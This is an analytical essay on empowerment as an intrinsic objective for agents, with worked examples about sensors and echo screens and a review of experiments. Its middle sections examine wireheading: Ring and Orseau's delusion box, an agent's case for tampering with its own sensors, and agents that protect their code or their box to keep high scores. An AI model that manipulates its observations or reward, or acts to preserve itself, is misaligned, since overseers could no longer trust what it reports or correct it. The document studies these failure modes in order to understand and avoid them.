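| (10, 10) | 3.907 | 15.0 | 5.36 |
| (20, 0) | 3.248 | 9.5 | 5.36 |
| (20, 10) | 2.858 | 7.3 | 5.36 |
| (20, 20) | 2.807 | 7.0 | 5.36 |

Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the reading, which for a sensor with 20 possible readings is at most log₂ 20, or 4.322 bits. The best sensors at the source and at (10, 0) reach that limit exactly, so no other arrangement of 20 points could do better.

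The last column follows from the grid, where the agent can reach 41 cells in four steps from any starting point, and log₂ 41 is 5.36. Even with the best sensor in the experiment, the measured value is more than one bit lower. The agent can reach just as many cells from (20, 20) as from the source, so the fall from 4.322 to 2.807 bits doesn't reflect a loss of influence. Far from the source, a few steps hardly change which sampling point lies closest to it, so most of the 41 cells produce overlapping readings.

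The winning layouts also changed shape with distance from the source. Up to 11 cells away, they were clusters of points, which roughly track the agent's distance and direction from the source. From 12 cells outward, they were arcs, which track only the direction of the source. Klyubin and colleagues regard this switch as a strength of the measure, because nobody had specified what the sensor should detect. It also means the search selected whatever feature of the surroundings best registered the agent's own moves. Close to the source, repeated runs produced different layouts with exactly the same score.

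In a companion experiment, Klyubin and colleagues fixed the sensor, which had 16 possible readings, and evolved the actuators instead. The agent could have up to ten actions, each a jump of at most four cells horizontally and four vertically. At the three starting cells nearest the source, empowerment reached 4 bits, the maximum for 16 readings (log₂ 16). At the other three it was 2.807 bits. When the researchers allowed longer jumps, empowerment rose to 4 bits at all six cells. More powerful actuators cannot raise an agent's empowerment above this maximum.

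### Eyes in the dark

Klyubin and colleagues consider an agent that has eyes but lives in total darkness. Its eyes give the same reading whatever it does, so they add nothing to its empowerment. If sensors use energy or the brain has to process their input, and evolution favours high empowerment, the agent's descendants will lose their eyes.

If the agent can now produce a flash that its own eyes can see, flashing and not flashing lead to different sensor readings, which can contribute up to 1 bit of empowerment. Evolution for empowerment will then keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is otherwise useful. Klyubin and colleagues expect the maximization of empowerment to push evolution to "exploit all existing and newly appearing communication channels".

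A flash carries the same single bit from the agent's muscles to its eyes whether it lights up prey or empty water. In their 2013 survey, Salge and colleagues describe a more practical adaptation to the dark, in which a fish makes sounds and listens for their echoes off nearby objects. The fish learns about its surroundings from the echoes, but the channel from making a sound to hearing it would have the same capacity if the fish learned nothing useful from them.

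Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove a result with the same structure. Their agent faces a machine with a display and an alarm. The alarm will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off for good, or keep the display on and never get that answer.

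The display shows a digit that depends on which button the agent presses and a colour that depends on chance. It has four possible images but carries only 1 bit, because the colour contains no information about the button. The alarm carries zero bits, since nothing the agent does affects it. Readings of the display and the alarm alternate, so an agent that keeps the display on averages half a bit per step, and an agent that inspects averages zero. Viteri and colleagues prove that only agents that never inspect achieve the highest average. An agent would learn about the machine by inspecting it and learns nothing from the display, whose rule it already knows. Empowerment is still higher with the display on, because the display is the only thing the agent controls.

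### Adding a reading

An extra reading cannot lower the capacity of the true channel, because one can always ignore it. The valve robot, for example, moves one cell and sets the valve at each step. Over three steps, it can produce 16 different readings (4 bits) if its camera shows only its position, and 32 (5 bits) if the camera also shows the valve.

The robot sets the valve three times, but seeing the valve adds only 1 bit because the camera shows only the final setting. If the valve fed a canal that kept each step's water separate, and the camera could see the whole canal, there would be 16 × 8 = 128 possible readings, or 7 bits. The calculations below leave out the canal.

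None of these cameras lets the robot do anything new. As Salge and colleagues note about the pushable box, a new sensor only lets the agent distinguish states it could already reach.

A new reading usually raises the capacity only if the agent can affect what it measures, as with the pushable box, but it can also help by making another reading less ambiguous. Suppose the robot's only sensor measures the water level below the valve. Opening the valve raises the level by one notch, and so does rain, which falls half the time. A level of zero means the valve is shut, and a level of two means it is open. A level of one, which occurs half the time, could mean either, so the capacity is half a bit. Adding a rain gauge raises the capacity to a full bit, even though the robot can't affect the rain, because the robot can always work out the valve's setting from the two readings.

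### Covering or blurring a reading

Covering the camera leaves the valve robot with only one possible reading, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero, at any horizon. The robot can still open and shut the valve, and the water still flows to the same places as before.

Partial losses of sensing give intermediate values. A camera that shows only the robot's column on the grid can give seven different readings after three steps, so the capacity is 2.81 bits. If the camera shows both position and valve but a loose cover blocks it half the time, at random, the capacity is half of 5 bits, or 2.5 bits.

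None of these changes could have raised the score, as the data-processing inequality guarantees. If someone blurs the reading S into a coarser or noisier reading S′, the chain from actions to readings gains one more link:

A → R → S → S′.

By the same inequality, S′ contains no more information about the actions than S does, so empowerment cannot rise. Abel and colleagues prove a version that also covers agents that react to what they sense. Their version requires each blurred reading to depend on the agent's actions only through the original reading.

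This requirement rules out a blur that the agent itself controls. If the robot's wheels and valve have rusted solid and it can only open or close its lens cap, its empowerment is 1 bit, because it can choose between seeing the room and seeing darkness. If the cap were also stuck, open or shut, its empowerment would be zero. A cover that stays in place or moves by chance cannot raise empowerment, but one that the agent operates can, because it is an actuator whose state the agent can both influence and observe.

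### A camera that faces an echo

Instead of covering the robot's camera, which discards information, one can point it at something else. Suppose it faces a screen that is wired to the robot's controls and displays the last three commands. Each command is one of eight, so after three steps the screen can show 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different images, and the robot's empowerment is log₂ 512 = 9 bits.

On the grid, many of those 512 sequences have the same outcome, because the order of the moves does not affect the final cell and only the last valve setting remains. The screen shows a different result for each sequence.

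| What the camera shows after three steps | Distinct readings | Sensor-based empowerment (bits) | World-state empowerment (bits) | Influence on position and valve (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because of a cover | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Column only | 7 | 2.81 | 5 | 5 |
| Position | 16 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Position and valve | 32 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A screen with the last three commands | 512 | 9 | 9 | 5 |

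The last column is the capacity of the channel from the robot's commands to its position and the valve. This capacity doesn't depend on the sensor. Cutting the wires to the wheels and the valve would reduce it to zero, but with the echo screen the robot's empowerment would still be 9 bits, the highest possible score, because the screen would still display the commands. With the camera covered, empowerment is zero even if the robot is in full working order.

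The 9-bit reading is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the screen is part of the world state. Without the screen, the robot's world-state empowerment is 5 bits. Once the screen is running, the robot can bring about 512 different world states in three steps, one for each image, so its world-state empowerment is also 9 bits. If the screen was already running while the camera faced the grid, turning the camera raised the sensor-based score from 5 bits to 9 and left the world-state value at 9. If someone switched the screen on as the camera turned, both values rose from 5 to 9. In both cases, the reading carries no more information than the world state.

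Comparing the two kinds of empowerment therefore does not reveal the screen, because the gap between them is zero, just as it is for a camera that accurately shows both the robot's position and the valve. The difference between the screen and the camera appears only when one specifies which part of the world matters, here the position and the valve, and measures influence on that part alone.

### The upper limits

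Two limits apply to every sensor. The reading can't contain more information about the actions than there is in the choice of actions, and it can't contain more than its own entropy. If the agent has |A| possible actions at each step and the sensor has |S| possible readings, then

Eₙ ≤ the smaller of n log₂|A| and log₂|S|.

For the valve robot, n log₂|A| is 3 × 3 = 9 bits. The echo screen reaches this limit, so no other sensor could give higher empowerment over three steps. When the channel ends at the world state instead of a sensor reading, the number of possible states replaces |S| in the bound. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* gives a bound of this kind for each step.

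In the sensor-breeding experiment, the number of possible readings was a tighter limit than the actions. Five actions over four steps could have carried 9.29 bits, but 20 possible readings could carry only 4.32. With a real camera, the actions will usually be the limit, because even an image of a thousand black-or-white pixels can carry 1,000 bits, far more than most agents could put into a short series of commands.

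The excess an echo can produce also grows with the horizon. After ten steps the valve robot can reach 121 cells, each with the valve in either setting, which makes 242 states, or 7.92 bits. Adding a screen that shows its last ten commands raises this to 30 bits, and the screen needs only thirty black-or-white squares.

These limits assume that the sensor has a finite number of readings. If readings vary continuously, log₂|S| no longer gives a finite limit, and the score depends on how finely the sensor measures. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* notes that the information can become infinite in an idealized system without noise. Real sensors always have some noise, which keeps the information finite. One can also fix a resolution ε and treat readings within the same interval of width ε as identical.

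*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* takes the approach of adding noise to the sensor and limiting the strength of the agent's actions. In the simplest case, with one action and one reading, its formula reduces to

½ log₂(1 + signal/noise),

where the signal is the variance that the agent's actions can produce in the reading and the noise is the variance of the sensor's errors. If the signal is 15 times the noise, empowerment is 2 bits. Replace the sensor with one whose typical error is half as large, and the noise variance falls to a quarter, so the ratio becomes 60 and empowerment rises to 2.97 bits. The agent has gained almost a bit from a better instrument, with no change in what it can do.

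### What a perfect echo costs

Salge and colleagues described the equivalent of an echo screen in 2013, imagining an agent that can sense its position and every action it has taken. Each action sequence then produces its own reading, so in every situation the agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sequences. An agent that knows and controls everything therefore has no reason to prefer one place to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after the gods of the Trojan War, who had to act through humans of limited power and knowledge.

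The same would be true of the valve robot. With its camera on the screen, it would score 9 bits on open ground, in a dead end, or with its wheels off, even if it had no information about its location. A lost robot with only a position sensor would estimate zero. Salge and colleagues conclude that empowerment can guide an agent only if there are limits on what it can sense and do, but they leave open how to choose those limits.

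An agent can reach the ceiling without such a screen if the measure uses the whole run of readings, or the agent's memory, instead of the last reading. If a smaller screen displays only the latest command, the last reading gives 3 bits, but the run of three readings gives all 9. A robot with no screen also scores 9 bits if it remembers its commands and its memory counts as part of the reading. Someone who computes empowerment can therefore build an echo into the measure by accident when deciding what to include in the reading.

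A sensor filled with the agent's own commands also has no room for other information. Abel and colleagues prove this using plasticity, their term for the amount of information that flows from an agent's observations to its actions. Over the same stretch of time, the sum of an agent's empowerment and plasticity can't exceed a limit set by the length of the stretch and the number of possible observations or actions, whichever is smaller. If empowerment reaches that limit, plasticity is zero, and the agent's observations can't affect its actions.

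Their illustration is a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the room at one end, the lever has no effect and the light changes at random, so the mouse has no control but can learn the most from watching. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, and the mouse learns nothing from the light except what it has just done. The valve robot facing its screen is like the mouse in that last room, and its camera will still show three commands if the canal bursts its banks.

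## Whether an agent that maximizes empowerment would tamper with its sensors

The valve robot's empowerment rises from 5 bits to 9 when its camera faces an echo of its own commands instead of the grid. A robot that chose its actions to maximize empowerment would therefore seem to have a reason to turn the camera toward the echo. Researchers have studied this kind of tampering in other agents, and they usually call it wireheading, which means raising a score by interfering with its measurement instead of achieving what the score stands for.

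### Rats with a pedal

The term goes back to experiments on rats in the 1950s. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), the psychologist was using a hand-held button to send brief currents into a rat's brain when he noticed that the rat kept returning to the spot where it had last received one. Olds and Milner published the finding in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954), and later experiments let the rats control the current themselves.

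Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reviews those experiments. Each step on a pedal sent up to half a second of current through an electrode in the rat's brain. With the current off, rats pressed about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. With electrodes in the most effective places, they pressed up to 7,000 times an hour. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Well-fed rats crossed a grid that shocked their feet to reach another pedal, and they put up with more painful shocks than rats that had gone a day without food would bear to reach a meal. The effect depended on where the electrode was, and rats with electrodes farther forward in the brain slowed down when they had the pedal all day.

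Olds thought the current excited cells that normally respond to rewards such as food and sex, so the rats got the signal without the food. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) traces the word "wireheading" to rats that neglected eating to activate the wire, and treats the same behaviour in an AI system as something designers must prevent.

A rat that maximized empowerment would have a reason to keep the pedal within reach, but no reason to press it thousands of times. A pedal that produces a sensation gives the rat two distinguishable outcomes, which can raise its empowerment by up to 1 bit. Empowerment measures what the rat could do, so the pedal contributes the same amount whether or not the rat presses it.

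### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, turned wireheading into a thought experiment. They place a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent. At each step the environment produces an observation oᵉ, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives

o = d(oᵉ).

Each action the agent takes combines an ordinary action on the environment with a program that sets which function the box applies. At the start, the box leaves every observation unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that there is a box, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to think one likely.

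They consider four agents, all variants of AIXI, an idealized agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run AIXI, but using an idealized agent rules out poor planning as an explanation for what the agents do.

| Agent | What it gets utility from | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward signal that arrives as part of each observation | Yes, to report the maximum reward at every step |
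| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to show the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently |

For the reward-seeking agent, the argument compares two expected values. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Suppose the agent tries to use the box. If the box exists, the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step, and if not, it gets at least 0, so its expected reward is at least P. Now suppose it doesn't try. It expects r̄ if there is a box and at most 1 if there isn't, so its expected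 reward is at most P r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will use the box once

P > P r̄ + (1 − P), which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work will switch to the box by the time P exceeds 0.67. If it expects 0.9, the threshold is 0.91. An agent that expects more from honest work has to be more certain of the box, but the threshold stays below 1 unless honest work already earns the maximum reward. Hibbard adds that the agent can bring P as close to 1 as it likes by exploring. The argument compares the worst case for using the box with the best case for leaving it alone, so the agent may well switch at a lower P.

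The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence, because its utility halves with each step of delay. If it could reach its goal in five steps without the box, and the box could within two steps show it a series of observations that satisfied the goal, it would use the box once P exceeded 2⁻³, or one in eight.

The reward-seeking agent can overwrite only the reward, so it still receives information about the world from the rest of each observation. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents must replace the observations themselves, so they lose that information.

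The knowledge-seeking agent mostly avoids the box because it wrote the box's program and so learns almost nothing from the output. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the condition that the box cannot generate random observations, since an agent that seeks the unpredictable might otherwise get an endless supply of them there. Hibbard also notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau call them "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems.

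*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) proves that, under three assumptions, the best policy for a reward-seeking agent is always to manipulate its observations. The assumptions are that some manipulating action always yields the maximum observed reward, that honest actions always yield less than some limit below the maximum, and that the manipulation is available in every state. A version of each assumption also matters for empowerment.

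### The box and the definition of empowerment

Ring and Orseau did not consider an agent that maximizes empowerment. The rest of this analysis applies their box to the definition of empowerment, so it reasons from definitions rather than experimental results.

Suppose the box shows the agent one fixed picture. The reading is then the same whatever the agent does, so empowerment is zero, as it is with a covered camera. This holds even if the picture shows a full tank, a won game or a maximum reward. Empowerment is also zero if the box shows random static or a film that plays by itself, because neither depends on the agent's actions. An empowerment maximizer that wireheads in the classic way, by fixing its signal at the best possible value, therefore gets the lowest possible score.

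Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare wireheading to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers anyone who enters it the most pleasant delusions. They say a reward-seeking agent would enter. An empowerment maximizer would refuse if the delusions ran by themselves, but might enter if it could control them.

Next, suppose the agent can choose one of 1,024 pictures, after which the box locks. Just before the choice, the agent can bring about at least 1,024 different readings, so its empowerment is at least 10 bits. Afterwards only one reading is possible, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that seeks states with high empowerment would therefore do best never to make the choice.

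Locking the program removes all empowerment only if the program's output doesn't depend on the agent's later actions. If the program only distorts the camera's image, those actions may still influence what the agent sees, but never more than they would with the undistorted image. A box locked into displaying the agent's commands would be an echo screen, and the agent's empowerment score would be high. Ring and Orseau's box can't display the commands once its program is locked, because the program's only input is observations from the environment.

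Finally, suppose the agent can send the box a new program at every step. For each possible reading s, it can send the program "show s". It can therefore bring about every one of the |S| possible readings, without noise and in a single step, so its empowerment is

log₂|S|.

This is the upper bound for any sensor with that many readings. For a camera of 1,000 black-or-white pixels it is 1,000 bits, compared with 5 bits after three steps for the valve robot's untampered camera. The box can add so much because each program counts as an action. With one program for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ images the camera can show, the robot gains 2¹⁰⁰⁰ new actions, all of which act on its own camera.

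A camera the robot hasn't tampered with could reach the upper bound on empowerment only if the robot could produce every possible image by changing the world in front of it. The robot can nearly always produce fewer images than that, so an agent that maximizes empowerment has reason to prefer a box it can keep reprogramming.

The empowerment maximizer and the knowledge-seeking agent respond to the same box in opposite ways. The knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing from a picture it chose itself, so it has no use for one. Such a picture does count toward empowerment, because the agent chose it. Random static may attract a knowledge-seeking agent, but it adds nothing to empowerment.

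### Two published results that come close

The empowerment maximizer that Viteri and colleagues studied keeps its display on instead of inspecting the machine. It does not rewrite its sensors, so their result doesn't settle the case of the box. But its preference for the display holds at every horizon and discount rate. If the agent inspects with probability s, its long-run average empowerment is (1 − s)/2 bits per step, so any chance of inspecting lowers the score. The preference disappears only if the agent adds up its empowerment forever without averaging or discounting. The total is then infinite for any agent with some chance of keeping the display on, so many policies tie.

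In a related case that Csaky calculated, an agent can either inspect a hidden 4-bit variable that it needs for a task or control an unrelated 8-bit variable. The empowerment maximizer controls the unrelated variable and learns nothing about the hidden one, so it succeeds at the task 6.2% of the time, the rate for guessing among 16 possibilities. Csaky computed every case exactly, so the failure comes from the objective and not from a poor search for the best policy. The unrelated variable is part of the world, and the agent leaves its sensors alone, but the calculation would be the same if the eight bits were pixels in a delusion box.

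### How the horizon affects the choice

A real box would have limits. Suppose the valve robot can slide a panel in front of its camera and, at each step, make the panel show any of 64 pictures, none of which resembles the grid. The robot still moves and sets the valve as before. Its empowerment depends on the horizon and on whether it can remove the panel again.

| Horizon (steps) | Honest camera (bits) | Panel fixed in place (bits) | Panel the robot can remove at any step (bits) |
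|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 6.58 |
| 5 | 6.17 | 6.00 | 7.09 |
| 10 | 7.92 | 6.00 | 8.26 |

A panel fixed in place gives the robot a higher score than an uncovered camera at horizons of up to four steps. From five steps on, the uncovered camera gives the higher score because the robot can bring about more than 64 combinations of position and valve setting. A removable panel always raises the score because the robot can produce the 64 pictures as well as every reading it could get from the uncovered camera.

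A longer horizon doesn't always favour untampered sensors, though, because the advantage of an echo screen grows with the horizon. The result also changes if empowerment is measured over all the readings instead of only the last one. The fixed panel then carries 6 bits per step and the untampered camera 3, so the panel gives higher empowerment at every horizon.

The horizon in the empowerment formula is separate from how far ahead the agent plans. A robot that looks three steps ahead for states with high empowerment will not find a panel six steps away, no matter how high the robot's empowerment would be there.

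### Whether the agent can foresee a change to its sensors

An agent can plan to tamper only if its model includes the possibility. It acts on what Wilson and colleagues call its subjective empowerment, which it computes from its own beliefs. If the valve robot's model assumes that the camera always points at the grid, the robot will predict no gain from turning it towards the echo screen. The objective gain would still be 4 bits, but the robot would have no reason to pursue it.

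This ignorance is unlikely to last in a capable agent. To use a movable camera well, a robot has to predict what it will see after moving it. Csaky's model allows for such predictions by dividing every sensor into settings that the agent controls, such as where a camera points, and conditions that depend on the world, such as the lighting. An agent with such a model can plan changes to its sensors the way it plans anything else.

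Tampering is also harder to discover by accident for an empowerment maximizer than for a reward-seeking agent. Olds's rats settled at the pedal after only two or three presses because the first shock was already a reward. An empowerment maximizer gains nothing from a single picture from a delusion box. It has to learn which command produces which picture, and until then its model treats the box's pictures as noise. Salge and colleagues described how an agent may avoid a barely explored region for this reason, and it might avoid a new box too.

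### Present sensors or future sensors

Even an agent that foresees the change to its sensors must choose which sensors to use when it scores the future. Suppose the echo screen is already running behind the valve robot, and the robot considers turning its camera around. If it scores the result with the sensor map it would have after turning the camera, it gets 9 bits. If it uses its present sensor map, it counts the outcomes that a camera still facing the grid would distinguish. Turning the camera doesn't change that count, so the robot gains nothing by doing it.

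The standard definition includes the sensors in the world state, so it uses the future sensors, and a robot that follows it will count the 9 bits. Scoring with the present sensors changes the measure, and is one of the proposed remedies.

Everitt and Hutter similarly distinguish agents that maximize reward from agents that maximize a utility function of the world's state. In their example, a chess-playing agent gets a reward of 1 for winning. If it can alter its reward sensor, it has a reason to do so, because it can predict that the altered sensor will report 1 whatever happens on the board. An agent that assigns utility to the position on the board gains nothing from altering the sensor, because the position stays the same. Hibbard gives an everyday example of the same attitude. People who care about their dogs can use what they know about them to judge that they are content in another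 room, out of sight. They would want to avoid any delusion that made this knowledge inaccurate.

An empowerment maximizer's objective is defined in terms of its sensor readings, not a state of the world such as a won position in a game. Its designers therefore have to specify which sensors count and for how long.

### The cost of getting there

The 2025 proof for reward-seeking agents assumes that the manipulation is available in every state. In practice an agent may have to travel, spend energy or go without useful readings for a while. Suppose the valve robot must disconnect its camera for k steps to rewire it, with a score of zero during that time, and afterwards has 9 bits at every step instead of 5. Suppose also that it multiplies the value of each later step by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1. Rewiring is then worthwhile if

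9γᵏ > 5.

With γ = 0.9, the robot will accept up to 5 steps without a camera, and with γ = 0.99 it will accept up to 58. A patient agent will therefore tamper in some cases where an impatient one would not.

An agent that moves to whichever neighbouring state has the highest empowerment would never start tampering, because the first step reduces its empowerment from 5 bits to zero. Such an agent could still tamper gradually if each small change to its sensors raised its empowerment a little.

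### Survival and keeping the box running

Ring and Orseau also asked what happens when the environment can alter or delete the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box already receives the maximum reward at every step, so it only has to keep receiving it. For a simplified case, they argue that the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. It can still detect threats because it needs to overwrite only the reward and can leave its other observations intact.

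The prediction-seeking agent faces a harder choice, which Ring and Orseau call a "cruel dilemma". It needs information about the world to survive longer, but real observations lead to prediction errors, which lower its utility.

An empowerment maximizer with a box would face a dilemma similar to the prediction-seeking agent's. Its empowerment falls to zero if it loses its power supply or the box breaks, so an agent that plans far enough ahead has a reason to protect both. But at the upper bound, the agent's commands determine the entire reading, so it couldn't use the reading to detect a flood. If the reading is large, the dilemma is milder than for the prediction-seeking agent. With a camera of 1,000 pixels, the agent could leave ten pixels for a view of its surroundings and give up at most 10 bits, or 1% of its score.

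So the agent would not necessarily become passive once it had tampered with its sensors. Ring and Orseau suggest that their goal-seeking agent might seek safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating before it settled into using the delusion box. An empowerment maximizer could do the same, and some of these actions could greatly affect other people.

### A dispute over empowering people

The same question is central to a dispute about AI and human values. In the essay "Empowerment is (almost) All We Need", Jacob Cannell proposes that a safe AI system could maximize people's empowerment instead of relying on a detailed model of human values, because knowledge, wealth, health and influence help with nearly any long-term goal. The sensors that such a system might tamper with would be a person's own senses.

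A critic replied that people want friends, status or understanding for reasons other than control, and only later notice that having these things is more empowering than lacking them. The critic said people do not arrive at these values by asking "what's optimal for ensuring my control over my sensory stream?" The critic compared this with the theory that people enjoy music because it is compressible, meaning it contains patterns that can be described briefly. Music is compressible, but a machine that searched for the most compressible sounds would not produce music. Similarly, a machine that searched for the greatest control over a person's senses need not produce a good life.

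Cannell answered that, for most agents, maximizing long-term empowerment is nearly the same as maximizing the ability to reach their true long-term goals, whatever they are. Cannell attributed the differences mostly to short planning horizons and a preference for immediate rewards, and suggested that an AI system could learn people's short-term values separately.

The critic is right about what scores highest. The echo screen, for example, gives the greatest possible control over a sensory stream but shows nothing that anyone values. An AI system wouldn't necessarily put a person in front of such a screen, though. That depends on whether the system can foresee the effect, which sensors it uses to score the future, and what it would have to give up to make the change.

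Cannell's answer doesn't work for sensor-based empowerment. With its wires cut, the valve robot still scores 9 bits in front of its echo screen, but it can't keep a village dry or reach any other goal on the grid. A longer horizon makes this worse by raising the echo's score further. Cannell acknowledges that a command that repeats whatever the agent types would nearly maximize the original measure in a world of text, and that a mirror would score highly in a three-dimensional one. Cannell therefore prefers to measure influence on the state of the world, and the claim about long-term goals is best read as referring to that measure.

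Measuring influence on the world's state still leaves the agent some reason to switch on the echo screen, because doing so raises that measure too. Another participant in the discussion described a more extreme case, in which a machine encrypts a person's actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person would have enormous influence over the state of the world but couldn't use it to bring about anything they wanted.

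Cannell's essay partly answers this. Some sequence of keystrokes would give its reader control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, but nobody can work out which one, so a realistic measure should count only outcomes that the agent could feasibly find. That would exclude the encrypting machine, because the person can't predict what any action will do, but not the echo screen, because the valve robot knows exactly which image each command will produce.

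## What experiments show about agents and the signals they control

The argument that an empowerment maximizer would turn its camera toward an echo rests on definitions and small worked examples. No experiment seems to have tested it directly, but several come close. Ji and colleagues trained empowerment maximizers for *Scaling Empowered Agents* (October 2026), in larger simulated worlds than earlier researchers had managed. They had to choose by hand which variables should count in each world, and the agents' behaviour followed those choices.

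### Estimating empowerment from skills

Craftax-Classic is a fast version of the survival game Crafter in which each observation consists of 1,345 numbers. Worlds like this have too many action sequences to list, so Ji and colleagues estimate empowerment from the agent's skills instead. A skill is a way of behaving, such as kicking a ball to the left, and each skill has a random code z. The agent starts in some state s₀ and carries out a skill. A separate program, the classifier, then predicts the code from a later state s₊.

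A good guess is possible only if the skill left a recognizable mark on the world. Suppose code z comes up with probability p(z), and the classifier gives probability q(z|s₀, s₊) to the code the agent really used. The average of

log₂ [q(z|s₀, s₊) / p(z)]

can't exceed the mutual information between the skill and the later state. With eight equally likely skills, a classifier that is always certain of the right one gives 3 bits, and one that always gives the right one a probability of one half gives 2 bits.

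The average is a lower bound on empowerment because the classifier may overlook real differences and the agent may not have learned the skills that would make the most difference. This version of empowerment is closed-loop, since a skill can react to what the agent observes along the way.

Another program chooses where the agent starts each skill. Its reward is the estimated empowerment of the states it visits, so it learns to seek places from which the agent can carry out many distinguishable skills. In the physical simulations, it controls the agent for 100 steps, and then a randomly drawn skill takes over for 300. Ji and colleagues describe the agent as accruing power and then spending it.

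### Choosing what counts

Ji and colleagues warn that an agent can gain empowerment by changing "controllable but meaningless variables". They therefore give the classifier only selected state variables. The agent still observes the full state, so it can walk and balance as before, but a skill counts toward the score only if it affects those variables.

| Simulated world | Variables that counted | What the agent did |
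|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" with a ball in a closed arena | All 42, including joint angles and the positions of ant and ball | Walked to the middle of the arena and stayed; its skills then took it in different directions |
| The same arena | The ball's position (2 numbers) | Walked to the ball; its skills then kicked and dribbled it in different directions |
| BuilderBench, a robot gripper with three cubes | The cubes' positions (9 numbers) | Moved behind the cubes and stayed; its skills then knocked them in different directions |
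| Craftax-Classic | The inventory (12 numbers) | Gathered materials, made tools, and avoided or killed enemies |

The arena is the only one of these worlds in which Ji and colleagues compared two choices of which variables to count. When all 42 counted, including those for the ball, the ant could score well just by having room to walk, and it had the most room in the middle, away from the walls. When only the ball counted, walking raised the score only if it moved the ball.

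The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the starting positions also differed. When everything was counted, the ant started in a corner region and the ball lay 1.5 metres past the centre. When only the ball was counted, the ball lay at the centre and the ant started 80% of the way there. The shorter walk may have made the ball easier to find, but it hardly explains why the skills in the first setup sent the ant to different places while those in the second moved the ball.

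The estimated scores rose during training in both cases, but they do not show which ant had more influence because they measure control over different things. From any given state, the true empowerment over the ball alone can't exceed the empowerment over all 42 variables, since those variables include the ball's position. Counting only the ball therefore leaves out more of the ant's influence, including any control over variables that Ji and colleagues would call meaningless.

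In Craftax-Classic, the researchers left health, hunger and thirst out of the score because an agent could have raised its score by learning to lower them, for example by damaging its own health. With only the inventory counted, the agents reached 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run after a billion steps. The best earlier method without external rewards had reached about 5.5.

The agents also built shelters out of plants and crafting tables. A finished shelter is not in the inventory, so protection from enemies can affect the score only indirectly, by keeping the agent alive to gather and use more materials. Ji and colleagues also trained agents with a reward only for staying alive, and these learned to survive but not to make the more complex items, so survival alone does not explain the tool-making.

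### High scores with little control

In some variants of the method, the score rose without a matching gain in useful control. By default, the classifier for the physical simulations trains on pairs of states from anywhere along a run. One variant instead branches many skills from the same starting state, which follows the definition of empowerment more closely. When all 42 variables counted, this variant gave high scores to an ant that barely moved, because the classifier had learned to recognize skills from tiny differences in the state. The variant worked well when only the ball or the cubes counted.

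Another variant used a more flexible classifier. When all 42 variables were counted, it scored higher than the standard method, but the ant explored less and ended up farther from the middle. When only the ball was counted, the ball reached 280 of the arena's 576 one-metre tiles during training, compared with 539 under the standard method, and the learned skills barely moved it.

The experiments don't separate two possible explanations. The classifier may have overfitted, finding patterns in the training data that would not appear in new runs, in which case the score was wrong. A high score for a twitch can also be correct, because joint angles vary continuously. In a simulation with little noise, thousands of slightly different leg positions are distinguishable, and an ant that can choose among them has many bits of influence over its own joints.

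To limit this effect, Ji and colleagues add random noise to the states that the classifier trains on. Differences smaller than the noise then no longer count, much as when a sensor has a fixed resolution. They also judge the agents by separate measures, such as the distance to the ball or the number of achievements.

Those measures also revealed mismatches in the other direction. In Craftax-Classic, scores from the classifier trained on arbitrary pairs of states collapsed while the number of achievements stayed high. A different change to the reward produced more than nine achievements per run, the most of any version, but the scores were no longer estimates of empowerment. Given the mismatches in both directions, the score did not reliably indicate how much the agent could do.

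None of these agents tampered with a sensor. Before training, the researchers chose which variables would count toward the score, and no action could change that choice. The experiments do show that a learning agent can get a high score from trivial control over its own body if the designers count the variables that make this possible.

### Location as the only sensor

In the block world of Salge and colleagues, the agent can move and can pick up, place and destroy blocks. The score counts only the agent's final location. At each turn, the program tries 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions for each possible next action and counts how many different locations they lead to. It then takes the action with the highest count.

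Salge and colleagues put agents with three different bodies into identical worlds, each three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth in the lowest five layers. After 1,000 turns, the worlds looked quite different:

- An agent that could climb one block at a time had dug into the ground and used the earth to build staircases to the upper levels.
- An agent that could fly had dug out the central column and destroyed the blocks, which were only obstacles to it.
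- An agent that could neither climb nor fly had usually left the world as it was, because it could not get out of a hole once it had dug one.

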